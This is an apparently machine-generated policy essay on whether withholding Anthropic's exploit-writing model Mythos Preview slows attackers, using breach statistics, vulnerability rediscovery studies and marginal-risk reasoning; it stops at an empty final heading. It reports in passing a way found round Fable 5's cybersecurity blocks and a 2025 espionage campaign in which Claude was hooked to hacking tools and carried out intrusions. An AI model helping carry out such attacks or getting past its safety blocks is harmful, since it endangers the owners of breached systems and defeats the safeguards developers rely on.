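# Does withholding an AI hacking capability slow attackers who have other sources of exploits?

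## What is being withheld, and why might it make no difference?

AI developers sometimes keep a model from general release because they expect people to misuse it. In April 2026 Anthropic, a US AI company, did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic gave the model to a selected group of organisations that maintain or protect widely used software, so that they could repair it first. Critics replied that withholding the model would barely slow attackers, because criminals and state hackers already break into computers without it and other developers would soon offer something as good.

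### One flaw, from discovery to attack

FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on many servers, had a vulnerability for 17 years. A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. This one was in NFS, a service that lets computers share files over a network. When a certain kind of login message arrived, NFS copied up to 400 bytes of it into a block of memory with room for only 96, and the surplus overwrote whatever lay next to the block. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model found the mistake. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview the source code and a prompt that amounted to asking for a security flaw, and it worked through hundreds of files over several hours with no further help.

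A vulnerability does no damage until somebody works out how to use it, and an exploit is the working code or procedure for doing so. For the FreeBSD flaw, the surplus bytes had to make the machine run fragments of its own code that would add the attacker's key to the list of keys that open the administrator's account. Those instructions took more than 1,000 bytes and only 200 would fit in a message, so Mythos Preview spread them over six messages. With that exploit, anyone on the internet could have taken full control of a vulnerable server without a password. The researchers worked on test systems cut off from the internet. The harm comes from exploitation, which is the use of an exploit against real systems whose owners did not agree to it.

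A well-meaning finder tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to write a fix. When the flaw is publicly disclosed, it receives a standard public identifier called a CVE, which for the FreeBSD flaw is CVE-2026-4747. The record gives the date, the affected vendors and the severity, and it usually names the finder (Mosk, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, 2026). If attackers had found the FreeBSD flaw first and used it before disclosure, it would have been a zero-day, which is dangerous because owners usually have no fix to install. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), uses the term more broadly, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about. Its figure of "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" therefore does not show how many of these flaws attackers were using.

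A flaw remains dangerous after disclosure because each owner still has to install the maintainers' fix. Until then the flaw is an n-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed, usually with a fix, but still works against systems that haven't been updated. Open-source software also has a patch gap, the time between a fix appearing in public code and the fixed version reaching users. During that time an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the mistake. Carlini and colleagues tested whether Mythos Preview could build exploits from this kind of public information. They gave it 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000.

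An attacker can use a model with these skills to find flaws that nobody has reported, or to turn published fixes into attacks on systems whose owners haven't installed them yet (n-day attacks). Giving defenders the model early helps with unreported flaws, but it may make n-day attacks a bigger problem for a while, because each repair gives attackers another published fix to study.

### What Anthropic held back, and from whom

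Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The advance was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic's public model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, already found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere the researchers looked, but it could rarely exploit them. Asked to attack flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so none of these exploits was a complete attack on a Firefox user. Mythos Preview also took over Linux machines from an ordinary user's account, but after several thousand scans it still could not exploit any of the remote flaws it had found in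 the kernel.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names exploit development as a primary motive for the limited release, and the research group Epoch AI judged the model a major advance on that skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. The most valuable thing Anthropic withheld, then, was an easy way to turn a flaw into an attack. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. An attacker's substitute (any other model, tool, exploit or skill that does the same job) has to match that, and a program that only points out suspicious code falls well short.

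Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Selected defenders could use it through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. It expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wanted the most important systems repaired first. Maintainers had by then fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, and a general release would have let anyone use it to look for the rest.

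Many defenders were left out of the programme. Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China and Russia, which excluded Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky among others, and Mosk notes that independent researchers could use only public models. These researchers search other companies' software for flaws, often for a reward for each valid report, and about 7,200 such people and teams were credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, bringing in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic predicted in the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

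### Three forms of withholding

The strictest form of withholding is no release, where nobody outside the developer gets the model. Defenders can still benefit, because the developer can search other people's code for vulnerabilities and report what it finds, but it can only search as much code and send as many reports as its own staff can handle.

Releasing the capability to selected defenders, as Glasswing did, adds many more people who know their own software to the search for vulnerabilities. It delays attackers, but also every defender the developer did not pick. It works only as long as no recipient leaks access.

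Under a looser arrangement, the developer releases the model to the public but withholds a capability by blocking misuse. On 9 June Anthropic launched a single new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems screened for cybersecurity requests and passed them to a weaker model. Selected defenders got Claude Mythos 5, which lacked those blocks. This works only if the blocks hold. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way round them, though the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic conceded that complete prevention is probably impossible. It has since widened access to the unblocked version, in August through its security products and in October through a three-tier verification programme for security professionals.

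All these arrangements rely on the developer running the model on computers it controls. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, then run and modify it. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a skilled user can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. Once an open-weight model matches a withheld one, an attacker no longer needs to get past access controls.

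### The case that restriction changes little

The critics' argument is counterfactual. It compares the world in which Anthropic held the model back with one in which it did not, and finds little difference for attackers. In premises it runs as follows:

1. Attackers already exploit flaws without the model.
2. Others will find the same flaws that the model finds.
3. Equivalent models will soon be available to attackers.
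4. So restricting one model changes little, and it may cost defenders, who lose a tool they could have used.

Versions of this argument appeared within days of the launch. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that researchers thought smaller, cheaper, openly available models could already do much of what Mythos did. Their main evidence came from AISLE, an AI security firm, which showed that such models could detect several of the security flaws described in Anthropic's announcement. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, and David Lie cited the same result in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, and saw no reason to think Mythos Preview was unique. Some open-source developers concluded that Anthropic should release the model so that every defender could use it.

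AISLE's test supports less than this, because its researchers already knew which stretches of code held the bugs and gave those to the models. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another AI security firm, told Nolan that the hard part was finding weak points among millions of lines and then confirming that they led to a real exploit. Someone could cut a large program into pieces and feed each one to a small model, but they would have to build that system and sort the false alarms from the real finds. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thought smaller models might match Mythos in more skilled hands. If so, withholding Mythos hardly affects experts but does affect people who lack their skill.

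Each premise also proves less on its own than it seems to. Hardly anyone disputes that attackers already have exploits, but an attacker with ten may still do more damage with a hundred, or with one that opens a system the ten do not reach. Rediscovery, the independent finding of the same vulnerability by a second party, affects both what attackers gain from release and what defenders gain from repairs. If separate searchers tend to find the same flaws, attackers will find many of the model's flaws without it, but each flaw that a defender repairs is also more likely to be one that attackers held or would have found. If searchers seldom overlap, repairs leave attackers' private stocks largely intact, while release would give attackers flaws they would otherwise have missed. Whether equivalent models will arrive "soon" depends on how long repairs take, since six months is a long time for a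 browser that updates itself overnight but a short time for a government planning its defences.

### The reply: a delay that defenders use

Anthropic accepts the premise about equivalent models in its case for withholding. If it expected to keep the capability to itself indefinitely, it would have no need to hurry its partners. The case therefore depends on the diffusion lag, which is the time between a capability first appearing in one model and attackers being able to get it elsewhere. It also depends on what defenders do during that time, while they have the capability and attackers do not.

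Carlini and colleagues compare the arrival of language models with that of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they later became a standard tool for securing software. The researchers expect language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers too, but they want protection in the period before that, when attackers might gain more.

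Commey states that such a head start requires the selected defenders to finish deploying their protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Finding a flaw or writing a fix is not enough until the fix is installed. Supporters of withholding therefore have to show that the lag was long enough for repairs to reach the machines that attackers would have hit, while critics have to show more than that the lag was finite.

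### Marginal risk

The dispute is over marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what attackers could do without it. The idea comes from an earlier argument about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask how much such models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology. They propose assessing this in six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) also lists. An assessor specifies the threat, examines the existing risk without the model, examines the existing defences, gives evidence of the risk that release would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that there was too little research to complete these steps for several kinds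 of misuse, including cyberattacks.

Withholding a capability prevents only the harm that its release would have added, so it protects nobody when this marginal risk is zero. The marginal risk depends on the attacker. Commey observes that a state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal a model, train a copy on its outputs, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. An opportunist with little money or skill may have none of these options, so the same model can add a great deal to what the opportunist can do and almost nothing to what the better-resourced attackers can do. Marginal risk also changes over time, because each new public model increases what attackers could do without the withheld one.

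Anthropic soon made the same kind of argument as its critics. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way round Fable 5's blocks. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone, but it objected that the capability shown was widely available elsewhere. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the government lifted the order on 30 June, reported that weaker models, both Anthropic's and its competitors', found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. This does not contradict the April decision, which was based on exploit development, where Anthropic believed there were no substitutes. The June case concerned routine bug-finding, which many other models could do.

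### Stopping, slowing and reducing harm

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions. The easiest is whether withholding the capability stops exploitation. It does not, because attackers can exploit other flaws and use other tools, and Anthropic itself expected rivals to catch up within about a year. Anthropic did not claim that withholding would stop attacks, so critics do not refute the company by showing that attacks continue.

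Withholding slows exploitation if attacks come later, or less often, than they would have if everyone had received the model on 7 April. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so the answer has to come from evidence about attackers' existing stocks of exploits, rediscovery and the diffusion lag.

Withholding can affect total harm differently from how it affects attackers' speed, because harm also depends on what defenders do. A policy might slow attackers by three months and still increase harm overall if it kept hospitals and small software projects from repairing their systems for a year. It might also reduce harm without slowing well-equipped attackers, because it held back opportunists or because Glasswing's partners fixed flaws that the well-equipped attackers would later have used.

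## Do attackers already have all the exploits they need?

The critics are right that attackers exploit flaws without Mythos Preview. But the critics' conclusion follows only if attackers already have so many ways to break into systems that a new supply of exploits would hardly change what they do.

### How intrusions begin

Two annual reports count how attackers first get into a network. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, pools data from police, incident responders and other organisations, and its 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Mandiant, a Google business that investigates intrusions for victims, reports on its own cases from 2025. Both periods ended before Mythos Preview existed, so the figures show what attackers could do without it. The Verizon column below comes from Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach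 entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) and Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). The other two columns come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

| Way in | Verizon, all breaches | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% | 27% |
| Phishing (deceptive messages or calls) | 16% | 17% | not listed |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 10% |
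| Access handed over by another intruder | not listed | 10% | 30% |
| Guessing passwords by brute force | not listed | not listed | 20% |

Exploits were the most common way intrusions began in both general counts. In Verizon's data, they rose from 20% to 31% in a year, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 editions. But about two-thirds of intrusions began some other way, and in Mandiant's separate count of break-ins to cloud services, exploits accounted for 6%.

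Many of the other routes need no software flaw. One criminal group tracked by Mandiant calls a company's help desk, pretends to be an employee and asks for a password reset. Other criminals collect passwords with infostealers, programs that copy saved logins from infected computers. Initial access brokers then package the stolen logins and sell them to ransomware groups. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak had suffered it in the 95 days before the attack.

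Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings, reports that the median time between one group's break-in and the handover to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. A ransomware group that buys access this way may never need to write an exploit.

### Old flaws, public code and bought zero-days

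Attackers who use exploits can often rely on flaws that the software's maintainers fixed long ago. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which owners of affected systems have a strong reason to repair first. But Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full repair had risen from 32 days to 43.

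Security researchers also publish working exploit code, partly so that defenders can test their own systems. The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* from Flashpoint, a security firm, counted 21,667 vulnerability disclosures in the first half of 2026 and found public or functional exploit code for 19% of them, or about 4,100. Flashpoint knew of 239 flaws under active exploitation in the same period. Attackers therefore leave most of this code unused, though some of it is probably unreliable or aimed at software that few people run.

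Zero-days are much scarcer. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google tracked 90 that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Some buyers get theirs from exploit brokers, who pay researchers for undisclosed flaws and resell them, or from commercial spyware firms, which sell governments complete surveillance tools with the exploits built in. Google could attribute 42 of the 2025 zero-days. It firmly traced the first use of 15 to spyware firms and of 12 to states, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026), and linked another nine to groups that were definitely or probably after money, according to TechInformed.

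The spyware market is evidence that attackers don't have every exploit they want. Governments would have little reason to pay spyware firms if they could break into a well-maintained phone with old flaws and free exploit code.

### How soon attackers use a flaw, and how often

Published figures on the time from disclosure to exploitation seem to contradict one another. Kutscher gives a mean of minus seven days for 2025, meaning exploitation came on average a week before the fix. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. Garrity's data come from VulnCheck, a company that keeps a larger catalogue of exploited flaws than CISA's.

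The two numbers measure different things. A flaw that attackers used for six months before the fix counts as about minus 180 days, and a few of these can pull a mean below zero even if most exploitation comes later. A median barely moves. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's report, shows how wide the spread is. Of the 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026:

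- 23% were in use on or before the day of publication;
- 15% followed within 31 days;
- 32% followed later in the first year;
- 30% had been public for more than a year, including 11% for more than four years.

Attackers rely on both new and old flaws. The share of exploited flaws already in use by the day they were published shows no clear trend. It was 23.6% in 2024 and 29% in 2025, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), and 23% in early 2026. Verizon's announcement describes AI as shrinking the defenders' window "from months to mere hours", which may be true of some attacks but isn't yet true of the typical flaw in VulnCheck's catalogue.

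Most flaws never reach such a catalogue. Mosk followed about 103,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 and checked which were known to have been exploited by 28 October 2026. The share was 2.4% for the products of the Glasswing firms, 1.6% for Chinese firms, 1.4% for 26 other large firms, and 1.5% for the thousands of remaining vendors. These are minimum figures because unnoticed attacks aren't recorded. Detection can also be slow. For Chinese products, mostly routers and cameras, the first evidence of exploitation came a median of 175 days after the flaw was published.

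Attackers were already using 57% of the Glasswing firms' 221 exploited flaws when the flaws were published, compared with 41% at the remaining vendors. This is partly because vendors often learn of a zero-day only when someone detects an attack. But it also means that attackers often find or buy flaws in the most widely used operating systems, browsers and network products before the flaws are disclosed.

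### The argument that exploits are not the bottleneck

Critics infer from facts like these that something other than exploits limits how much damage attackers do. Attackers have many routes into a network and use only a small part of the exploit code available to them. In the critics' view, attackers lack people to work through each compromised network, ways to turn access into money, or a reason to do more damage, so a new supply of exploits would mostly go unused.

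Security analyst Adrian Sanabria argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that ordinary criminals want easy money and won't do extra work unless something forces them to. He had seen no increase in zero-day use by mid-September 2026, but reports of a rise in AI-assisted attacks came soon after, that autumn. His best guess was that flaws disclosed years ago were "keeping attackers well fed", so criminals had no reason to ask a model for new ones.

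Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that a skilled team with resources can already get into any organisation it wants using traditional techniques, and that anyone who has paid for a penetration test (a simulated attack on their own systems) knows this. Kutscher similarly concludes that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures.

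The best statistical support for the view that attackers already have enough exploits is that exploitation grew much less than the number of known flaws. Garrity reports that vendors and researchers published 45% more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 newly published flaws within 31 days, almost the same number as in the equivalent periods of 2024 and 2025. If a shortage of flaws had been holding attackers back, they should have exploited more of the new ones. Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for flaws in general.

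### Where the inference fails

This evidence is limited because nearly all of it comes from a period when attackers either had no such model or couldn't get Mythos Preview because Anthropic was withholding it. A steady count of zero-days could mean that attackers didn't need more, as critics of withholding would say, or that zero-days were still expensive, as supporters would say. The jump in disclosures doesn't settle the matter, because it gave attackers more flaws to read about, usually with fixes, but attackers still had to write the exploits themselves.

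Attackers may ignore 98% of flaws because they already have better options, or because writing a reliable exploit for most of them would cost more than it would bring in. If the reason is cost, an AI that writes exploits cheaply would lead attackers to use more of these flaws. Attackers also leave free public exploit code unused, which gives some support to the first explanation. But published code often works only against one version of a program under ideal conditions, and turning it into a dependable tool takes skilled labour.

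Old flaws are also a less reliable supply of exploits than Sanabria's phrase suggests. Munera reports Verizon's estimate that the chance of attackers returning to a known exploited flaw roughly halves by 30 days, again by 90 days and again at around nine months. After a year it is about the same as for a flaw that nobody ever exploited. Attackers therefore have to keep replacing their exploits. They can do that today because there are so many old flaws to choose from, but the supply would shrink if defenders used AI to clear their backlog of repairs.

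Mandiant's record of 2025 shows that new flaws mattered even though the old ones were all still available. The three flaws it encountered most often in its investigations were in business servers made by SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and all three were zero-days when attackers first used them. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before there was a fix, and six more started using it afterwards. Mandiant's clients are organisations that hire professional investigators, so its cases probably include fewer of the small, badly maintained networks that Sanabria has in mind. His argument fits those networks better than it fits large companies that patch.

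### What cheap exploits would change

Attackers would mainly gain a wider choice of targets. Suppose 100 companies use an obscure accounting program, and a criminal expects to clear an average of $200 from attacking each one, after paying for everything except the exploit. The campaign is worth $20,000, so it would lose money if a skilled developer charged $50,000 to write the exploit, but it would be profitable if a model could write it for $1,000, roughly what Anthropic's researchers paid for one of their Linux exploits. If 50,000 such companies used the program, the campaign would be worth $10 million, and somebody would have paid the developer even without the model.

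Cheaper exploits should therefore matter most for specialised software with few users, which has had some protection because it was too much trouble to attack. Attackers already target small products when the flaws are easy to exploit. A third of the newly exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in early 2026 were in website management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins. A capable model could make the harder flaws in small products just as easy to exploit. But it wouldn't help a criminal whose labour on each victim costs more than the victim pays.

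Attackers would also benefit from developing exploits faster. VulnCheck's median of 80 days is longer than the 43 days that organisations typically took to repair the flaws on CISA's list. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but they suggest that many owners who patch at an ordinary pace still do so before the first attack. An attacker who could routinely turn published flaws into exploits as fast as Mythos Preview did would reach those owners before they patched.

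An AI hacking capability could also give zero-days to groups that could never afford them. A criminal campaign from 2025 gives an idea of the damage one zero-day can do. A group using the extortion brand CL0P exploited a single undisclosed flaw in Oracle E-Business Suite, a widely used product for running company finance and operations, from August and possibly from July. It stole documents from many organisations and sent its extortion emails in September. The malware it installed on Oracle servers was the one Mandiant found most often in its 2025 investigations.

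There is less evidence that attackers would use a model this way. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 people whom Anthropic had banned from its models for malicious activity. Munera reports that 55 known malicious programs already used the typical technique these users asked about, and that fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques. But the models these users had were weak at writing exploits, so their requests don't show what they would have done with a strong one.

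### A state service, a ransomware group and a novice

A well-funded state service has the least to gain from an AI hacking capability. It employs people who find zero-days, can buy more, and can stay hidden once inside. Kutscher describes spies who remained on network equipment for nearly 400 days. Such a service is still short of skilled staff and undetected exploits, because each zero-day loses much of its value once the vendor fixes it. Even capable services don't have an exploit for everything. Several of the groups that started using the SAP flaw only after the fix were suspected Chinese espionage teams. A model would let such a service attack more targets at once and save its best exploits for the hardest ones.

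Spies may gain more from AI's labour than from its exploits. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, disrupted by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the attackers connected Claude to ordinary open-source hacking tools and let it carry out most stages of the intrusions. Although Claude was a public model, the campaign got into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. This supports the critics' view that attackers already have the exploits they need, but it also shows that AI can relieve the labour shortage that the critics consider the real constraint.

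Ransomware groups have many ways to break into networks, but usually no zero-days of their own. One group behind the Akira ransomware enters through known flaws in network equipment, and one behind its rival Qilin uses stolen or guessed passwords. Getting paid is harder, since 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data refused to pay. More access of the same kind wouldn't change that, but a zero-day in a popular business product might, because it lets a group steal data from many large companies before any of them can install a fix. Few criminal groups have managed this so far, and a cheap AI that writes exploits would make it possible for many more. Of the three attackers, ransomware groups probably have the most to gain from exploits themselves.

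A novice lacks skill more than exploits. Beginners can also get free code and stolen passwords, but they still have to pick a target, get the code to work against it, and move through an unfamiliar network without setting off alarms. Public models have already helped with these tasks. Guru and colleagues examined 832 banned accounts and found more low- and mid-skill users using Claude for live operations in the later part of the year they studied. However, Anthropic assigned the risk ratings and saw only the users it caught, and better detection may explain part of the change.

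A model that carries out the whole attack would matter most to novices. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do that. He cites a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which a model has to take over a simulated company network by itself. Only Mythos succeeded reliably in the first round, but another model did so within a week. The simulation probably had no defenders working against the model, and Booz Allen didn't publish what each attempt cost. Sanabria thinks even a five-figure cost might deter attackers while they have cheaper ways to break in.

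## How often do separate searchers find the same flaw?

Withholding a model keeps a flaw from attackers only if they don't find it some other way. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years. In April 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other. By contrast, nobody reported the FreeBSD flaw for 17 years until Mythos Preview found it. The critics' second premise, that others will find what the model finds, holds only if most flaws, like Heartbleed, are found independently by more than one searcher.

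### Two estimates from 2017

The lower of the two main estimates comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. Ablon and Bogart studied 207 flaws from the private collection of a group that finds vulnerabilities and keeps them secret. They thought the collection resembled what a sophisticated state might hold. They measured how many of the flaws later became public because somebody else had found them. The security news site CyberScoop reports that the share was 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years.

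*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used flaw reports sent to software makers, who often mark a later report of the same flaw as a duplicate or credit both finders. The paper counted how many flaws of high or critical severity (for OpenSSL, medium as well) had reports from at least two parties.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
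| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The 15% to 20% rate often quoted from this study comes from its first version, which Herr and colleagues published in July 2017. They later learned that some of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeat reports from one person or from Google's own automated testing system. They checked the records by hand and published the lower figure in October. The corrected overall rate is a little over twice RAND's, and the rate for Android is still nearly four times RAND's.

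### Why the private collection overlaps less

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. A group that sells or uses exploits wants flaws that will stay secret, whereas a public bug tracker also collects shallow flaws that many people can find. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for bug reports, gave Herr and colleagues figures that fit this explanation. Its most severe flaws had duplicates 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels of severity.

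The studies also counted matches differently. Ablon's slides on *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* define the collision rate as the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. If a second spy agency found one of the 207 flaws and kept quiet, the find would not appear in RAND's count. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports, which a criminal has no reason to file. Both estimates therefore probably understate how many people knew about a flaw.

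Herr and colleagues could also detect rediscoveries of a flaw only until its fix came out, because few people report a flaw that is already public. That period may be as short as seven days for some open-source projects. Some records were incomplete too. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta with Heartbleed, so the best-known rediscovery isn't among the study's 340.

Other biases push the rate up. Some bug hunters submit the same flaw under several names to collect extra rewards. Others search a component because a well-known researcher has found flaws there, so their discoveries aren't fully independent. The RAND study's weakness is its small sample. Herr and colleagues estimate that only about 127 of its 207 flaws had dates good enough for this calculation.

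Neither study directly measured how many of the flaws found by a capable defender an attacker would also have found, which is what matters for withholding. RAND's figure is probably the better guide to hard-to-find flaws that an intelligence service would value, and the public reports to flaws in popular software that many people search. Before AI tools, a reasonable estimate is that another searcher would find 6% to 20% of flaws within a year.

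### Sparse or dense flaws

Security researchers debated overlap long before these studies, usually by asking whether flaws are sparse or dense. If a program has few flaws, each repair removes a good part of what an attacker could find, but if it has a great many, attackers will find others even after defenders repair hundreds.

Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and attackers find 600 of them in a year. Defenders, searching separately, find and fix 1,000. Attackers would have found 6% of the flaws that defenders fixed, so the repairs take away 60 of the attackers' 600. If the program has only 3,000 flaws and both sides find as many as before, attackers would have found 20% of the fixed flaws, and the repairs take away 200 of the 600.

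Real flaws aren't equally easy to find, however, so overlap can be high even when flaws are dense. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 flaws are easy to find and both sides find all of them. Defenders also find 500 hard ones, and attackers find 100 hard ones. Attackers have then found about half of the flaws that defenders found, and repairing the defenders' finds removes about 505 of the attackers' 600 flaws. Yet 9,000 flaws remain in the program, nearly all of them hard to find with the tools that both sides have used so far. A better tool could make many of them easy to find.

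The dispute affected whether people thought looking for flaws was worthwhile. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that finding and patching vulnerabilities did much good in the long run. Andy Ozment responded by counting the Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that credited more than one finder. According to Herr and colleagues, he got a rate of just under 8%, which suggests that patching takes some flaws away from attackers, though not many.

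Governments face a similar choice when their own hackers find a flaw. They can keep it for spying, or tell the software maker and lose it once users install the fix. The US government makes this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the flaw's value for intelligence against the danger of leaving it unfixed. A flaw that nobody else is likely to find is safer to keep. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (2017) points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, an honest process would seldom vote to disclose. Herr, discussing the uncorrected rates with CyberScoop, concluded instead that agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more strictly.

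The first version of Herr and colleagues' study also suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year. They removed that calculation from the revision because nobody outside government knows what the secret flaws are like. A small sample became public in 2016 and 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Others had already found one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak. That is a rediscovery rate of 20%, but the researchers warn against relying on it because the five may not be typical.

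An agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves everyone exposed to it, while Anthropic reports the flaws and withholds the tool that finds them. If separate searchers rarely find the same flaw, the agency's secrecy is fairly safe, but releasing Anthropic's tool would give attackers flaws they would otherwise miss. Anthropic is in a similar position to the agency while its reports wait for fixes, as more than 99% of them did in April. During that time it holds a list of unfixed flaws that someone could steal, as the Shadow Brokers stole the NSA's tools.

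### Duplicate reports in 2026

AI has probably made it more common for separate searchers to find the same flaw, and the clearest evidence comes from the Linux kernel. The kernel's developers used to handle most security reports privately until they had a fix. Since May 2026, the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* has told reporters to treat flaws found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find them at once, "often on the same day". Reporters must still withhold the reproducer, the code that triggers the flaw, and share it privately if maintainers ask for it.

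Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools" in a message that appears in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). He argued that handling reports privately made this worse, because people reporting a flaw couldn't see that someone else had already reported it.

However, one contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on a mailing list for open-source security, had seen "little evidence" of duplicates. He had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. A dozen reports is too few to show much, because even at the 12.7% duplicate rate that Herr and colleagues found, a set of 12 would contain no duplicates about one time in five.

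The kernel developers haven't given a rate for their claim, and bounty platforms and browser makers don't appear to have published comparable figures for 2026. Many more people appear to be searching, which should by itself raise the overlap. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that security reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the earlier rate. The reports had also improved, and the junk reports that led him to close curl's reward programme in February were no longer a problem.

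Attackers can use the same public tools as the people reporting flaws to Linux. For the flaws those tools find, the critics' second premise is probably close to true, and a maintainer who keeps such a flaw quiet for months takes a serious risk. But Mythos Preview was valuable partly because it found flaws the public tools missed. Duplicate reports from people using the same tools don't show how often someone without Mythos would find those flaws, although small models did recognise several of them when researchers supplied the relevant code.

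These duplicates also concern finding flaws, but Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its skill at exploiting them. Ten people may report the same memory error while only one can turn it into an attack. The 2017 studies don't establish how often that happens either, and Herr and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flaws they counted may not be easy to exploit. An attacker who finds a flaw but can't write the exploit gains much less than the rediscovery rate implies, so separate attackers should share working exploits less often than they share flaws.

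### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

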